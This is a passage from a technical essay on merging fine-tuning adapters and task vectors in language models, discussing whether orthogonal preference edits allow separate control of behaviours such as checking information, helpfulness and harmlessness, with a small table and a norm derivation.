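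None of this involved changing coefficients. However, Sun and colleagues measured how merging two adapters affected two of the search agent's habits: checking information before answering, and adapting its search to what it has already found. The values are percentages on 500 questions.

| Model | Checks information | Adapts its search |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2 | 23.6 |
| Adapter from the Qwen3 pair | 75.9 | 14.7 |
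| Adapter from the Search-R1 pair | 5.3 | 88.9 |
| Merged | 61.2 | 56.7 |

Each adapter strengthens one habit and weakens the other. The Search-R1 adapter almost eliminates checking, a severe side effect for anyone who wanted only more flexible searches. The merged model has a useful balance but doesn't have both habits at full strength.

The merged model's checking rate was 61.2%, well above the 40.6% midpoint between the other two models. Either half of the Search-R1 edit does much less than half of the damage to this habit, or the Qwen3 edit partly protects it. Testing a grid of coefficients would distinguish these explanations. A language model labelled the behaviour and the researchers verified the labels, so small differences deserve little weight, but a gap of about 20 points is not small.

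### Two limits on control

Orthogonality could disappoint someone who wants separate controls, because it may not prevent interference and may have a drawback of its own.

Erdogan's experiment gives direct evidence for the first limit. His ordinary DPO updates were nearly orthogonal in most layers but still interfered badly with each other. The experiment is small and has the faults described above, but its result agrees with those of the larger tests on code, mathematics and safety vectors.

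The possible cost arises because orthogonal edits don't reinforce one another. Take $T$ task vectors of length 1 in which every pair has cosine $c$. Suppose someone wants the merged update to reach as far along each vector as that vector does alone. The coefficient for each one is then $1/(1+(T-1)c)$, and the merged update has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{1+(T-1)c}}.$$

Four orthogonal vectors require an update of length 2. With a cosine of 0.4, which is about the value for helpfulness and harmlessness, an update of length 1.35 is enough, because each edit does some of the others' work. (At fixed coefficients of 1 the comparison reverses. The overlapping vectors' sum then has a length of 2.97, so the benefit depends on turning the coefficients down.)

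This arithmetic is certain, but it describes positions in weight space, so only experiments can show whether the additional distance matters in practice. Zhu found that his merges of six adapters collapsed because of the combined size of the separate changes, not the interaction between them. That supports the idea that distance harms a merged model, though his edits were skills rather than preferences.

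There is much less evidence that preferences benefit from overlap. Liang and colleagues' positive cosines and Sun and colleagues' successful merges are consistent with a benefit, but neither group compared overlapping edits with orthogonal versions of them. OrthAlign comes closest to showing that removing overlap does harm. With the HelpSteer2 data, training in separate directions left helpfulness 4 points lower than ordinary DPO did on Llama-3 and 6 points lower on Mistral-7B. With UltraFeedback, it left helpfulness slightly higher on both models. The losses could also come from having fewer directions available, or from the ordinary DPO models having traded harmlessness for helpfulness.

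Edits that overlap and reinforce each other can't be adjusted separately without correcting for the part they share. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a direct test of this correction would take fairly little compute. One could remove the harmlessness vector's component along the helpfulness vector, restore the harmlessness vector to its original length, and repeat the 25-point grid. If helpfulness then stayed constant as the harmlessness coefficient changed, orthogonality would have made separate control possible, and any drop in the best combined score would be the tradeoff.
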